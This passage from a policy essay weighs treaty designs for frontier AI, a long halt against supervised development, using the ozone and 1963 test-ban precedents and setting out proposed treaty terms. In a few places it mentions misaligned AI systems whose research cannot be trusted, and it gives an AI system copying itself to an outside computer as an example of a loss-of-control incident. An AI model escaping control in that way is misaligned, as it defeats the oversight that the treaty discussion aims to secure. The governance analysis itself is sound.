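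The concentrated chip supply chain is a more hopeful similarity to the ozone case, because a small number of producers could make restrictions effective worldwide. Some companies also want rules that bind their competitors. They would have a stronger commercial reason to support tighter limits if alignment research produced a safer kind of system that was nearly as useful, the equivalent of a CFC substitute. That possibility is one reason to include research funding in the treaty.

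If negotiators repeated the compromise of 1963, they would probably limit large training runs in declared data centres and leave out military sites, research on algorithms and AI work inside companies. The limits would still help, but developers could move dangerous work into the areas inspectors could not enter, and the public might think the problem had been solved.

Better monitoring may not settle the argument over inspections either. Daley describes a loop in which one side restricts access because it fears spying, this leaves some doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. More powerful analysis can make this worse, because it lets inspectors learn more secrets from the same data. How many inspections a government considers adequate is therefore partly a political choice, as it was when the two sides argued over three or seven.

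### A long halt or supervised development

People who agree that the race is dangerous disagree about what should happen once a treaty has stopped it. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Others prefer supervised development, in which the international body would let developers build somewhat more capable systems if they could show that the systems were under control.

Some critics complain that the halt has no clear way to end. Its supporters answer that the body could approve new systems once developers produced convincing safety cases, and that officials would by then know much more than anyone trying to write the conditions now. But once the body begins to approve systems, the halt has become supervised development. Since both plans could lead to supervised development, the main question is what researchers do in the meantime.

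Critics of the halt point out that alignment researchers need computing power as well as time, and capable AI systems both to study and to help with the research. A ban on most frontier research would slow this work. Supporters reply that a safety team could ask the body for more computing power when it needed it. That might work under a sympathetic body, but in the MIRI draft either the United States or China could refuse the request.

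Whether supervised development is safe enough depends partly on whether useful AI researchers can be built before dangerous ones. Its supporters hope to get a great deal of safety work from systems stronger than today's but still controllable. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because they fear that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that more capable ones would be more likely to solve it but also more dangerous to create. Either kind might also be misaligned, so people could not simply trust its research. If each generation carried a 5 percent risk, three supervised generations would carry a total risk of 14 percent. That might be worth accepting if the third generation could help solve alignment, but much less so if researchers needed thirty generations.

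The risks of a long halt also accumulate, because governments can leave the treaty or cheat. In strategy exercises run by some supporters of supervised development, agreements of this kind often broke down. If the chance of collapse were 3 percent a year, it would be 14 percent over five years and 60 percent over thirty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

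The two sides are closer than this makes them sound. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and their draft would let leaders end a longer halt early. Some critics accept that a halt might have to last for decades, and object only to the assumption that it must. Neither side knows how much each extra year would improve the chance of solving alignment.

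Both plans also require governments to find the chips, set up inspections and stop the race before they can choose between a halt and supervised development. If that takes one to three years, AI may by then be as capable as anyone can safely control, and even supporters of supervised development might want to pause.

### Moving through the stages

MIRI's hypothetical plan has six stages, the first four of which lead from joint declarations to a binding halt. In the first stage, the United States and China would also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 somewhat resembles this step. In the fifth stage, the world would use the halt to work on alignment,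 misuse and the concentration of power. In the sixth, it would apply the solutions and build superintelligence safely.

The plan therefore has a final goal, which partly answers the complaint about the halt. But it has no dates and no criteria for moving from one stage to the next. The two governments could exchange reports for a few years, enjoy better relations and never negotiate a limit.

Daley considers a more modest agreement that could serve as an early stage. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, but would not have to stay below a cap. Daley thinks both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last. On its own, this would reduce existential risk only slightly, but it would give inspectors practice and show which monitoring methods work.

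A government that hopes to tighten an agreement later faces a problem of timing. Early on, states are unsure who will gain from a new technology, so they agree on very little. By the time they know more, companies and agencies have adapted to the existing rules and resist changing them. This is a strong reason to write the later steps into the first treaty, even if they are some years away. Negotiators could borrow or adapt several terms:

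| Term | Precedent | Possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The next step happens by default | Montreal's 50 percent cut | Binding limits begin on a set date unless both governments vote to postpone them |
| A review with a stated purpose | The 1992 ozone review, set up to speed up the cuts | A yearly review that must propose stricter limits or publish its reasons for not doing so |
| A trigger tied to better monitoring | Missing in 1963 | Military data centres come under the treaty once monitoring devices pass a joint test |
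| A trigger tied to an incident | New | A serious loss of control pauses large training runs for 90 days |
| No growth in what the treaty leaves out | The opposite of Kennedy's promise to the military | A cap on chips at sites that inspectors cannot enter |
| Approvals that expire | New | Each approval lists the dangers that testers could not rule out, and lapses after a year |

The first term is probably the most valuable when decisions require consensus, because the default determines what happens if the two governments disagree. The monitoring trigger deals most directly with the failure of 1963, but it would achieve little if either government could block the joint test. An independent panel could run the tests and publish the results, as the ozone panels did with their findings. It would have to work quickly. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing methods for checking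 a full nuclear test ban, and wants short AI testing cycles that the parties can revise as they learn.

Incident triggers are harder to write, because a government that expects a pause has a reason to call a serious incident minor. The treaty would need to define incidents by facts that inspectors can check, such as whether an AI system copied itself to an outside computer. If the triggers paused development too easily, a government might leave the treaty the first time a pause made it lose a lead. The Montreal Protocol allowed a large majority to cancel its 50 percent cut, which may have made the automatic deadline easier to accept in 1987. A similar escape clause might persuade Washington and Beijing to sign an AI treaty that tightens by default, as long as neither could use the clause alone.
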